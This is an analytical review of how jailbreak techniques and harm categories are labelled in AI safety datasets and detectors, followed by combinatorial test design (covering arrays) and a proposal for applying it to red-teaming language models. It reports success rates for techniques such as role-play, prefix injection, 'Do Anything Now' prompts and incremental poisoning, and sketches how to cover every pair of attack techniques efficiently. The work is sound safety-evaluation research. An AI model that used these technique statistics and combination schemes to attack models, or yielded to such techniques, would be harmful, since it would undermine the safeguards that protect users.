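Kou and colleagues used the new labels to compare their own detector, LEPL-MLL, with SLDRO, an earlier method that trains on the averaged votes of several annotators. They report that SLDRO performs well when tested against single labels but does worse than LEPL-MLL against full labels, with a mean average precision of 0.445 compared with 0.503 on the Q-A data. To calculate this measure, researchers rank all items by the detector's confidence that a category applies. A category scores high if the items that belong to it come first, and the final figure is the average over all categories.

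One would expect the ranking to change if single labels mark correct answers as wrong. However, Kou and colleagues use accuracy for the single labels and mean average precision for the full ones, so the measure changes along with the labels. Mean average precision gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so a detector that handles rare categories well could move up for that reason alone. Calculating the same measure with both sets of labels would show how much of the change comes from the labels.

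Even with the same labels, results depend heavily on the choice of measure. On a second dataset, H-X-MLL, the best detector, LEPL-MLL, ranks a wrong category first for 27.3% of items. Several much weaker methods all have an error rate of exactly 28.9%, probably because they rank the same category first for every item. LEPL-MLL hardly improves on that constant answer, yet its mean average precision is more than twice that of some of these methods (0.206 against 0.087). The choice between them therefore matters much more to a developer who needs all the harm labels than to one who needs a single correct label per item.

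Kou and colleagues also report that their detector, LEPL-MLL, beats general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, which scored 0.30 on the Q-A data. The comparison favors LEPL-MLL because both of the study's main measures reward a good ranking, and LEPL-MLL gave each category a graded score while the general-purpose models gave only a yes-or-no answer.

The second of these measures, label ranking loss, shows the problem most clearly. It pairs each correct category for an item with each incorrect one, and gives the fraction of pairs in which the incorrect category scores at least as high. Suppose an item has two correct categories out of 15 and a model names only one. The missed category scores zero, the same as all 13 incorrect ones, so 13 of the 26 pairs count as errors and the loss is 0.5. A detector with graded scores could miss the same category at its usual threshold but still rank it above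 the 13 incorrect ones, for a loss of zero. GPT-4o's loss of 0.38, against 0.07 for LEPL-MLL, therefore partly reflects the form of its answers.

### Filling in missing labels with software

Kou and colleagues also tried to recover missing labels automatically. Their software compares each training item with similar items and adds labels that probably apply, which they call pseudo-labels. They present a theorem that training on pseudo-labels gives an expected error no higher than training on single labels and treating every category the annotator did not choose as absent.

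The proof measures the unreliability of a set of training labels by ξ, the highest probability, over all kinds of items and all categories, that a label is wrong. An earlier result gives a number of training examples that is enough to keep the expected error below a chosen limit. Apart from a slowly changing logarithm, this number is proportional to

1 / log(2 / (1 + ξ)).

More reliable labels therefore reduce the number of examples needed. Lowering ξ from 0.9 to 0.5, for instance, cuts that number more than fivefold. Kou and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels, which have a lower ξ, must lead to a lower error with the same number of examples.

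This does not follow, because the earlier result establishes how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary. If 10,000 examples are guaranteed to be enough for one method and 50,000 for another, the second might still do better with 20,000, since it may need far fewer than 50,000.

The proof also assumes that pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as single labels, on the grounds that they draw on extra knowledge. That assumption is hard to meet. With 15 categories and an average of 1.6 true labels per item, a correct single label and 14 blanks are wrong on only 0.6 of the 15 categories, or 4%. Pseudo-labels from software that gets 5% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong would be less accurate on average. Because ξ describes the worst case, the assumption could fail if the software reliably mislabels even one kind of item.

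The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, although the gains are modest. Adding the pseudo-labels raised mean average precision from 0.463 to 0.483 on the Q-A data, from 0.178 to 0.191 on H-X-MLL, and from 0.287 to 0.291 on R-A-MLL, a dataset of model responses. Kou and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

The method learns from fully labelled validation data as well as single labels. It uses the validation data to decide how many pseudo-labels each category should get and to learn which categories tend to occur together. Before Kou and colleagues added these two steps, their detector scored higher than SLDRO on two of the three datasets but lower on R-A-MLL (0.287 against 0.298). Software may therefore be able to extend full labels to more items, but only after someone has fully labelled an initial set.

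### Technique labels in the Rome data

Giarrusso and colleagues labeled each of their 1,364 conversations by hand with every technique they found in it. They sorted the techniques into seven families and added two categories, one for ready-made triggers that software had discovered and one for plain requests.

| Category | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
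| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or invents a harmless-looking context | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Hides the request in a complex or distracting task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses arguments, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or escalates gradually | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
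| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes the wording, spelling, language or script | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | Reuses a trigger that software discovered | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Excluding the plain requests leaves 1,254 conversations with 2,347 category labels, an average of 1.87 per conversation. Keeping only one label per conversation would therefore preserve at most 53% of the labels.

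The 178 successful conversations in this group average 1.81 categories of technique, and the failed ones average 1.88, so the students who succeeded did not use more categories than those who failed. They may still have used more techniques, because two techniques from the same category count once. Role-play and fictional framing, for example, both belong to the first category.

The labels also describe whole conversations, which contain almost three attack messages on average. A student might try role-play, get a refusal, and try an encoding in the next message. That conversation would have both labels even though no single message combined the two techniques. To distinguish retries from combined techniques, annotators would have to label each message, or at least record the order in which the techniques appeared.

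Prefix injection combined with objective juxtaposition did no better than prefix injection combined with other techniques, or than the strongest techniques used alone.

| Attack | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental poisoning, alone | 12 of 36 | 33.3% | 20–50% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 7 of 22 | 31.8% | 16–53% |
| Prefix injection, in combined attacks | 19 of about 61 | 31.1% | 21–44% |
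| Prefix injection with objective juxtaposition | 6 of 20 | 30.0% | 15–52% |
| Lexical techniques, alone | 12 of 41 | 29.3% | 18–44% |

Incremental poisoning starts with innocent messages and gradually becomes more harmful. Lexical techniques use short phrases or strings that tend to trigger unsafe behaviour. "Do Anything Now" is a well-known family of prompts that combines a fictional frame with conflicting goals. The intervals overlap almost completely, so there is no evidence that the best combinations beat the best single techniques. The data don't rule it out either, because the students chose which techniques to use on which tasks.

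One category in this multi-label dataset follows a single-label rule. The researchers applied the label "automatic attacks", in place of the seven families, only when a conversation relied primarily on a ready-made trigger. Their definition of lexical techniques, which belong to the obfuscation family, also includes triggers discovered by software.

The two categories each have 12 successes, so they may describe many of the same conversations. If the lexical attacks count as obfuscation instead, the other obfuscation attacks succeeded only once in 98 conversations. In either case, the obfuscation family's 9.4% success rate is a poor estimate of the rate for lexical techniques, which succeeded in 29% of the conversations that used them alone.

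### Models trained on single labels

A filter can have a multi-label design and still learn from single labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that checks prompts and responses and can assign any number of 14 harm categories and 11 attack strategies. But the researchers created its training labels by asking GPT-4.1 to choose one harm category for each unsafe item and one strategy for each unsafe prompt.

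These labels teach the model to give one answer. During training, the model assigns each strategy i a probability p_i, and its penalty for that strategy is

−[y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)],

where y_i is 1 for the strategy that GPT-4.1 chose and 0 for all others. Suppose that GPT-4.1 labels a certain kind of combined attack "roleplay" 60% of the time and "obfuscated" 40% of the time. The average penalty is smallest when the model outputs exactly those probabilities.

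Because every training item has one label, the ideal probabilities add up to 1, and at most one of them can be above 0.5. GLiGuard outputs every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or only the most likely label if none reaches that level. A model that learned its training data perfectly would therefore output only one of the two strategies in this attack. The real model may sometimes output both, but its training data contains no combined attacks with two labels.

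The listed strategies overlap, which makes it harder to choose one label. An encoded request for the system prompt, the model's hidden instructions, fits both "obfuscated attack", which describes a method, and "system prompt exfiltration", which describes an aim. Three other strategies, "prompt injection", "jailbreak attempt" and "instruction override", cover attempts to make the model disregard its rules, so the choice between them may be close to arbitrary.

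Safe prompts automatically get the strategy label "benign". A harmless request inside a role-play therefore counts as having no technique, and the model cannot learn from this data to recognise techniques independently of harm. In one error that Zaratiana and colleagues list, the model flagged a request for marketing help that began by telling it to ignore earlier instructions.

These flaws may not matter much for a filter that only has to block harmful prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues tested GLiGuard on five benchmarks using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The average F1 score was 87.0 with the basic safe-or-unsafe decision. It rose to 87.2 when a detected attack strategy could also trigger an alarm, and to 87.7 when a detected harm category could. The default version uses only the harm categories.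 Incomplete technique labels are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to count how often users attempt each kind of attack.

*Opir*, a family of filters by Stepanov and Smechov (2026), takes the multi-label approach much further, with 996 labels on three levels: 16 broad categories, 126 narrower ones and 854 specific ones. The filters can assign several kinds of toxicity, jailbreak or harm to the same text because, as Stepanov and Smechov point out, one message can express several at once.

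The three levels make it easy to overcount. A message about one specific harm could also count under the two broader categories above it, giving it three labels for one harm. Anyone calculating the average number of labels per item should therefore count labels at only one level.

Opir's training data may also contain fewer combinations than its design allows. Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in the list. Other models then modified the prompts to get past existing filters, and a panel of three models checked that they were still unsafe. The paper doesn't describe the panel looking for additional categories. If a prompt written for "harassment" also contains a threat, the second label may be missing.

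Neither paper tests whether its model names the right attack techniques. Stepanov and Smechov compare models on harm categories across 17 datasets, where their largest model averages 54% accuracy and GLiGuard 40%. Their jailbreak test only measures whether a model can tell that a prompt is a jailbreak, so it is unknown how well either model would label the techniques in a combined attack.

### Labelling rules compared

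A labeling rule can also discard labels that the researchers already have. In *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2025) built BiSceneEval, a dataset with 319 harmful requests and 433 toxic texts. They ran the texts through OpenAI's moderation model and kept only the highest-scoring category for each. A text that scored 0.99 for violence and 0.98 for harassment would count only as violence.

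The single-label rule saves no annotation effort, because the moderation model had already scored the other categories. It also fits badly with the dataset's definitions, which explicitly include content with violence towards a target under harassment. A violent threat therefore belongs to both harassment and violence, but the dataset can record only one.

| Dataset or model | Kind of label | Who or what assigns it | Labels per item |
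|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues, training data | 15 harm categories | Experts | One |
| Kou and colleagues, evaluation data | 15 harm categories | Ten experts, by majority vote | All that apply |
| BiSceneEval | 6 harm categories for requests, 5 for texts | Moderation model | One, the highest-scoring |
| Rome data | Techniques in seven families | The researchers | All that apply |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | 17 attack mechanisms | The benchmark's developers | One, the "dominant" mechanism |
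| GLiGuard, training data | 14 harm categories, 11 strategies | GPT-4.1 | One of each |
| GLiGuard, output | 14 harm categories, 11 strategies | The model | Several allowed |
| Opir, output | 996 labels for harms and attacks | The model | Several allowed |

Summaries of benchmarks often give the number of categories but not the labelling rule. Stepanov and Smechov describe BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 questions and answers, as covering 14 harm categories, and the related PKU-SafeRLHF as covering 19. In *TukaBench*, a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sort 343 new prompts into the ten categories of an earlier benchmark. These descriptions all leave out whether an item can belong to two categories. Zaratiana and colleagues do state that the annotations of Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset, are multi-label. Readers need this information to compare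 category counts across datasets, because two datasets with identical contents can have very different counts under different labelling rules.

Public technique labels are also much harder to find than harm labels. Giarrusso and colleagues name two public collections of multi-turn attacks with technique labels, each covering seven techniques. They add that Anthropic tagged the techniques in an older red-team dataset but did not release the tags.

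### The case for one label

Cost is the most obvious reason to keep one label per item. Annotators who have to mark every harm must consider all 15 categories, rather than stopping once they find the main harm. Kou and colleagues cite an annotation cost of about 1.5 cents per comment in an earlier toxicity dataset and argue that full labels for millions of items would be too expensive.

At that price, though, full labels for a moderately sized dataset are affordable. If ten annotators each received 1.5 cents per item, labelling all 88,762 of Kou and colleagues' training items would cost about $13,300. That may be too much for a university group, but it is very little for a large AI company. Attacks would probably cost more to label than comments, since conversations in the Rome data average 177 words and annotators have to know dozens of techniques.

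When software builds the attacks, labeling every technique takes almost no extra work. FAR.AI's software, for instance, recorded every technique it put into a prompt. TukaBench does something similar on a smaller scale. Its 343 new prompts have a version in an African language and, for six of the seven languages, a version that mixes the language with English. The subset names identify which prompts mix languages.

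For attacks written by people, a developer could keep single labels for most items and fully label a random sample. If the number of labels per item typically varies by about one, a sample of 400 would give the average to within about 0.1. The developer could then report roughly how many labels are missing from the rest. The sample would be much less useful for measuring rare pairs of techniques, because a pair that appears in 1% of attacks would turn up only about four times.

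Single labels also make totals simple, because the category counts add up to the number of items. Annotators can keep this advantage without losing the other labels by marking every label that applies and flagging one as the main label. Readers can then count the main labels to get totals and use the full set to study combinations.

### Agreement between annotators

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark's developers argue that single labels help annotators agree, which is only partly right. Suppose two annotators both see role-play and translation in an attack and consider them equally important. If each must choose one at random, they will agree only half the time, even though they see the same techniques. If both can mark every technique they see, they will agree completely. A fixed rule, such as always choosing the technique listed first, would also make them agree, but only by deciding for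 them which technique to leave out.

Multi-label schemes have a different problem, which is that annotators differ in thoroughness. If two annotators agree on each of seven families 95% of the time, independently of the other families, they will choose exactly the same set for only 70% of attacks. With 15 families, this falls to 46%. Exact matching is therefore a harsh measure of agreement, and gets harsher as the number of families grows.

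A gentler measure gives partial credit. For two sets of labels S and T, the Jaccard similarity is

J(S, T) = (number of labels in both sets) / (number of labels in at least one set).

If one annotator marks translation and role-play and the other marks role-play and false authority, they share one of three labels, so the similarity is 0.33.

Another option is to check agreement on each category separately, but this can look impressive for a poor reason. Most categories do not apply to most items, so annotators agree on many absences by chance. With 1.6 labels out of 15, the average category applies to about 11% of items. Two people who marked it at random at that rate would agree about 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

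κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only about 0.47, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to whole sets:

α = 1 − (average distance between sets for the same item) / (average distance expected by chance).

The distance between two label sets can be 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. If annotators' sets for the same attack differ by 0.3 on average and randomly paired sets differ by 0.8, alpha is about 0.63. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and when some annotators skip items, which is common in large projects.

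Giarrusso and colleagues report no measure of agreement for their technique labels, so readers cannot tell whether another team would find the same 1.87 categories per conversation. This matters because the technique families overlap. The researchers note, for example, that hiding instructions inside code or a file often combines obfuscation with cognitive overload, so two careful annotators could label the same attack differently.

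Taking a majority vote on each label settles disagreements between annotators but can also hide them. Suppose three annotators choose the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Each label gets two votes, so the final set is {A, B, C}, which nobody chose. If they choose {A}, {B} and {C} instead, no label has a majority and the final set is empty, even though all three saw some kind of harm. Publishing the individual votes, or the share of annotators who chose each label, would let readers see such cases.

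### How well a model labels techniques

GPT-5 did poorly in the Rome study's one direct test of whether a language model could label every technique, which would in principle cost little. Giarrusso and colleagues gave it the 91 successful conversations from their detection test, without the final response, and asked which techniques were likely to make the model comply. At the level of families, recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that GPT-5 also named, was 0.22 without help and 0.26 when GPT-5 had the researchers' list of techniques. For the more specific techniques on the second level, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.20 with the list.

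Naming the techniques is evidently harder than detecting an attack, which GPT-5 did in 78.0% of the same conversations when it had the list. Across all the successful conversations in the Rome data, 105 of the 330 category labels are for impersonation and fiction. A program that always gave this one answer would recover 32% of the labels, more than GPT-5 did with the list. The comparison is rough, because the 91 conversations leave out some tasks and the researchers may have averaged recall differently.

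The test may also understate what GPT-5 can do. The researchers asked it only for techniques that were likely to work, but the human labels include every technique in the conversation, so if GPT-5 left one out because it seemed to contribute nothing, that counted as a miss. When GPT-5 did not have the list, it described techniques in its own words and the researchers had to match these descriptions to their categories, so part of the gain from the list may come from better matching.

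Recall is also a weak measure on its own, because a model that named all seven families every time would score close to 1. Giarrusso and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm. That makes sense for a filter, but in a dataset a false label is as damaging as a missing one, because it records combinations that never occurred. Newer models may well label techniques better than GPT-5. A team that wants to use one should first compare its labels with human ones on a sample of attacks, counting both the labels it misses and the labels it wrongly adds.

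## Combinatorial testing and covering arrays in software engineering

Accurate labels show which combinations testers have tried but not which to try next, and there are usually far too many to test them all. Software engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a program can handle each setting well on its own and still fail when two particular settings are combined. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. A test that met only one of these conditions would not have revealed the fault.

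Testing every combination would reveal such failures but is seldom possible. A panel with 34 on/off switches has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, configurations. Combinatorial testing instead guarantees that every combination of values for any few settings, such as any two or three, appears in at least one test. Whether that is enough depends on how many settings must combine to cause a real failure.

### The interaction rule

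Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that stores and processes scientific data. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. One condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two for 93% and three for 98%, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

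The 2004 paper also reviews earlier studies of other software. Of 342 medical device recalls, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of those flaws, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less effective on planning software for a NASA spacecraft. It exposed over 80% of the bugs that affected the correctness of plans or the search for a workable one, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

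In the 2010 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues summarise this pattern as the interaction rule: most failures come from one factor or from two factors together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. The rule is a reason to test pairs first and then larger combinations, since they estimate that pairwise tests may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

Software engineers use "interaction" to mean any set of values that must be present together for a failure to occur. This is simpler than the interaction in a log-odds model, which measures how far a pair's success rate is from the predicted rate.

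Later evidence fits the rule. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. Again, no failure needed more than six factors, although researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance module. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, last updated in June 2025, nobody has found a failure involving more than six factors since the original studies.

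Most of this evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed, so it probably overrepresents simple ones. Suppose each particular value that a failure needs comes up independently in one use out of ten. A failure that needs two values would occur once in 100 uses, and one that needs six would occur once in a million. Many six-value failures may never be reported. The rule may therefore describe ordinary use better than it describes what an attacker could find by searching for rare combinations.

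NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* cites several studies in which tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. These comparisons avoid the reporting problem, but they are possible only for systems small enough to test exhaustively.

### Factors, values and t-way coverage

A factor is anything the tester can vary, such as the browser, and its values are the available options, such as Firefox. A constraint is a rule that makes some combinations invalid. In a word processor, for example, the same text cannot be both subscript and superscript. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage over valid combinations only:

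t-way coverage = (valid combinations of t values that appear in at least one test) / (all valid combinations of t values).

A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) is a table of N tests for k factors with v values each, in which t-way coverage is 100%. The number t is the array's strength.

A small example has three on/off factors, A, B and C. A full factorial design would take eight tests, but a CA(4; 2, 3, 2) covers every pair of values in four:

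| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three pairs of factors can each take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, which makes 12 value pairs. Each test contains three of them and none appears twice, so four tests cover all 12. However, the array leaves out 111, so it cannot reveal a failure that needs all three factors on. It also has no test with exactly one factor on, and its 3-way coverage is 50%.

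A tester might instead start with everything off and switch on one factor at a time: 000, 100, 010, 001. This also takes four tests, and it covers nine of the 12 value pairs, or 75%. But the three missing pairs are the ones with both factors on, so the tests cannot show what any two factors do together. The figure stays at 75% for any number of factors. With twelve on/off factors, one-at-a-time testing covers 198 of 264 value pairs, but none of the 66 with both factors on.

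In the tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs whose value pairs all appear in the tests. One-at-a-time testing scores zero on this measure. In one of their examples, four tests of four on/off factors cover 19 of 24 value pairs (79%) but fully cover only two of the six factor pairs. A coverage percentage is therefore much more useful with a list of the missing combinations.

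### How many tests are enough

Covering arrays save the most work on large systems, because each test covers many combinations. One test of a 34-switch panel covers 5,984 triples of switch settings, so 33 tests can cover every possible triple, and 85 can cover every combination of four settings.

Six tests can cover all pairs of settings for ten on/off factors. In the first test, every factor is off. Each factor is on in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, because two separate sets of three would need six tests and only five are available. Each pair of factors is therefore on together at least once. Since the sets differ, each factor is also on at least once while the other is off.

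The tutorial lists ten tests that NIST's free program ACTS produced for the same case. General-purpose software can handle many kinds of problems but does not always find the smallest array.

The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

v^t × log k.

The number of tests therefore grows slowly with the number of factors, but quickly with the number of values per factor and the strength. For 20 factors with ten values each, ACTS generates 215 tests to cover all pairs, 3,463 for all triples and 48,374 for all combinations of four. Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to use no more than eight to ten values per factor, start with pairs, and raise the strength until a round of tests finds no new failures. Testers also need a way to decide whether each result is correct, which can take more work than generating the tests.

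Random tests are a serious alternative. A given combination of t values has a 1/v^t chance of appearing in a random test, so N random tests cover an average share of

1 − (1 − 1/v^t)^N.

For pairs of ten-valued factors, 215 random tests should cover about 88.5% of the value combinations, close to the 88.8% in the tutorial. At strength four, a random set as large as the covering array covers 99.2%. The last few combinations are the hardest to cover, and random sets needed on average three to four times as many tests to reach 100%. A covering array is thus most useful to a tester who needs a guarantee that no combination is missing. It is less clear that covering arrays find more faults than random tests, since studies comparing the two reached conflicting results.

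### Whether coverage predicts faults

Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared coverage with fault detection in eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel. They generated more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests, either at random or with a method that spreads random tests apart. They measured how well different scores predicted the share of known faults each set detected.

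Coverage predicted fault detection best at strength three, where it explained an average of 59% of the variation, though this ranged from less than 5% in some versions of the experiment to about 95% in others. Qin and colleagues suggest that coverage at strength two reaches 100% too early to distinguish good test sets from better ones. At strength four and above, there are so many combinations that coverage becomes less sensitive to differences between test sets.

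The average correlation probably overstates how much coverage itself improves fault detection. Larger test sets cover more combinations and also find more faults, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. Comparing only sets of the same size would remove this effect. In three of the programs, a fault also counts as detected whenever a test contains one of the value combinations known to trigger it, so the measurement itself links detection to coverage.

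Qin and colleagues recommend coverage at a single strength over a weighted average of several strengths. Their evidence is weak, because the weighted average explained slightly more variation (60% against 59%). It did worse only on a second measure of correlation, where the published table repeats the weighted average's figures from the first measure, apparently by mistake.

The study also cannot show what happens when testers overlook a factor. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers left out some of each program's factors but also removed the faults that the remaining factors could not trigger. In practice, those faults would stay in the program, and a test set with 100% coverage would miss them.

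### Building an array with IPOG

Yu Lei and colleagues published IPOG, a widely used method for building covering arrays, in 2007. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, outlines the approach, which adds one factor at a time. For pairs, it works as follows:

1. List every combination of values for the first two factors.
2. Add a column for the next factor. In each row, choose the value that covers the most new pairs.
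3. If any pairs are still missing, add rows that contain them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every factor has a column.

For three on/off factors, the first step gives the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the first row, either value of C would cover two new pairs, so the software can choose 0. In the second row, C = 1 covers two new pairs and C = 0 covers only one, so it chooses 1. The same reasoning gives 1 in the third row and 0 in the fourth. The result is 000, 011, 101 and 110, the same array as in the earlier example, and it needs no extra rows.

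A fourth factor, D, adds 12 new pairs. If the software breaks ties by choosing 0, the rows become 0000, 0111, 1010 and 1101. These cover ten of the new pairs, but no row has B off and D on, or B on and D off. One row cannot contain both missing pairs, so the software adds two rows. A and C can take any value in these rows, so the software can leave them blank in case they can be used to cover pairs with a later factor.

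The finished array has six tests, although five are enough: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. IPOG misses this solution because it picks the best value for each row in turn, without looking ahead to the pairs that will be left over. This makes the search much faster but usually produces some extra tests. For a higher strength t, the method starts with the first t factors and counts new combinations of t values instead of pairs.

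### Constraints and unequal numbers of values

Constraints can increase the number of tests needed even though they reduce the number of valid combinations. Suppose that B and C cannot both be on in the three-factor example. This makes 011 invalid, but deleting it from the array would remove two valid pairs: A off with B on, and A off with C on. No single valid test contains both pairs, so the tester has to add 010 and 001. The array now needs five tests instead of four, although only six of the eight possible tests are valid.

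IPOG can apply constraints while it builds the array. The coverage formula should also leave out invalid combinations. Otherwise, the five tests would score 11 out of 12, even though no valid test could cover the missing combination.

Some constraints involve more than two factors. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a system running Internet Explorer on Linux must use a VPN instead of a local network. Any two of Linux, Internet Explorer and a local network are valid together, so a tester who checked only pairs could still produce an invalid test.

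Factors also tend to have different numbers of values. Grömping considers six factors with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 values, which have 3,360 possible combinations. An array of 56 tests covers all 287 value pairs. No smaller array can do so, because the two factors with the most values alone have 7 × 8 = 56 pairs. An orthogonal array, in which all value pairs for any two factors must appear equally often, would need 1,680 tests.

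For a continuous factor such as an amount of money, the tester has to pick a few values to represent the whole range. If a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300 but wrongly refuses exactly $300, tests with $200 and $400 would miss the error, even if they covered every combination of those values with the other factors. Kuhn and colleagues therefore recommend testing values at each boundary and just above and below it.

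### Sequence covering arrays

An ordinary covering array ignores order, but a device may fail only if someone connects it after another device. A sequence covering array is a set of tests that together put any t events in every possible order, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, two tests are enough for any number of events, because the second can reverse the first.

For t = 3 and four events, six of the 24 possible orders cover every ordered triple: adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba and dacb. Each contains four ordered triples, and together they contain all 24 exactly once. Ten events have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but 14 tests cover every ordered triple.

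The tutorial describes how testers used this method on a laptop system with five peripherals that they had to connect by hand. Connecting the peripherals, starting the computer, opening the application and running a scan made eight steps, which could be ordered in 40,320 ways. About 7,000 of these orders were valid and meaningfully different. The testers started with a ready-made sequence covering array and replaced its invalid orders, such as those that ran the scan before opening the application. They ended up with 19 tests.

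The order of whole tests can also matter, if one test changes the state in which the next one starts. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker) gives the example of a file system with an error that appears only when a program fills a file and then tries to write at its end. The paper's six tests include both actions but in the wrong order, so they miss the error until two of the tests are swapped.

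Running a pairwise covering array twice in a row guarantees that every value pair is eventually followed by every other value pair. Other tests may come in between, so this can still miss a failure that occurs only when two particular tests run back to back.

### Finding the combination behind a failure

A failed test contains many combinations, so the tester has to work out which one caused the failure. Grömping describes a simple method of listing every t-way combination in the failed tests and crossing out those that also appear in a passed test. In the 56-test array, this would leave one possible cause if only test 10 failed, but three if only test 36 failed.

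In the four-test array for A, B and C, a single failure always leaves three value pairs as possible causes, because each pair appears only once. If 011 fails, the cause could be A off with B on, A off with C on, or B and C both on. The tester can then run 111, which keeps B and C on but also switches A on. If 111 fails, B and C together are the likely cause. If it passes, A probably has to be off, and the tester can check the other two pairs with 010 and 001. If those pass as well, the failure requires all three values.

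The method can mislead when a failure involves more factors than the strength of the array. Suppose a failure needs A, B and C all on. In the five-test array for four factors, only 1110 fails. Each pair of those settings also appears in a passed test, so the tester rules out all three pairs. The three remaining suspects all include D being off, and all are wrong. Running 1111 would reveal the mistake, because it fails even though D is on.

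Some larger arrays can identify the cause without follow-up tests if the number of faults and the number of factors per fault stay within set limits. Grömping calls these locating and detecting arrays.

Crossing out combinations also assumes that the same test always gives the same result. If a combination causes a failure only some of the time, a single passing test can wrongly rule it out. Cody and colleagues note that many machine-learning models fail intermittently in this way, so testing each combination once may not be enough.

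## Applying covering arrays to red-teaming

In red-teaming, the factors are attack techniques, and each test is one combination of them that the tester sends to a model with a set of harmful requests. A covering array would give the tester a short list of attacks that together contain every valid pair or triple of techniques. FAR.AI's techniques are a useful example because Timm and colleagues report how many there are of each kind, although they drew their variants at random rather than building an array.

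### From a technique list to factors and values

The tester first has to decide which techniques can occur together. Techniques that exclude one another become values of a single factor, and techniques that can be combined freely become separate on/off factors. In FAR.AI's set, an attack has exactly one core strategy, at most one transformation, an optional follow-up and any number of augmentations, which gives 24 factors.

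| Factor | Options | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | One of 23 | 23 |
| Transformation | None, or one of 17 | 18 |
| Follow-up | None, or one of 6 | 7 |
| Each of 21 augmentations | On or off | 2 |

Without the "none" options, every test would include a transformation, and the results could not show how well a core strategy works in plain text.

These factors have 23 × 18 × 7 × 2²¹, or about 6.1 billion, combinations. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid ones in the hundreds of millions, so their validity rules must exclude most combinations. For example, a rule might forbid an augmentation that invents earlier turns when the core strategy already fills the message history. The calculations below ignore these rules, so a real array could be somewhat larger or smaller.

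If the transformation is a single factor, no test can combine two transformations. The 17 transformations form 136 pairs, and an array with 100% coverage would include none of them. FAR.AI left these pairs out because models often cannot read prompts that combine transformations, though this may change as models improve. A coverage report should therefore list the combinations that the array's constraints exclude.

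Some techniques have their own settings. For example, one of FAR.AI's techniques presents the request as structured data, which can be in JSON, YAML or XML. The tester can make the format a factor, with an extra value, "not applicable", for attacks that don't use the technique. Conditions other than techniques, such as reasoning level, can also be factors. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, so a tester who runs everything at a high reasoning level could miss combinations that work only at a low one.

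### The smallest arrays for FAR.AI's techniques

Two-way coverage of the 24 factors takes at least 414 tests, because a test can contain only one core strategy and one transformation, and there are 23 × 18 = 414 ways to pair them. Dividing the total of 3,557 value pairs by the 276 in each test gives a lower bound of only 13 tests, because it ignores this restriction.

It is also possible with exactly 414. Number the strategies s from 0 to 22, the transformations t from 0 to 17 and the follow-ups from 0 to 6. Give each strategy-transformation pair one test, with follow-up number

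(s + t) mod 7,

which is the remainder after dividing s + t by 7. Each strategy then meets all seven follow-ups, and so does each transformation. If the tester decides every augmentation by a coin flip, the 414 tests cover all the remaining pairs with a probability of about 99.6%. In the unlucky case, the tester can flip again.

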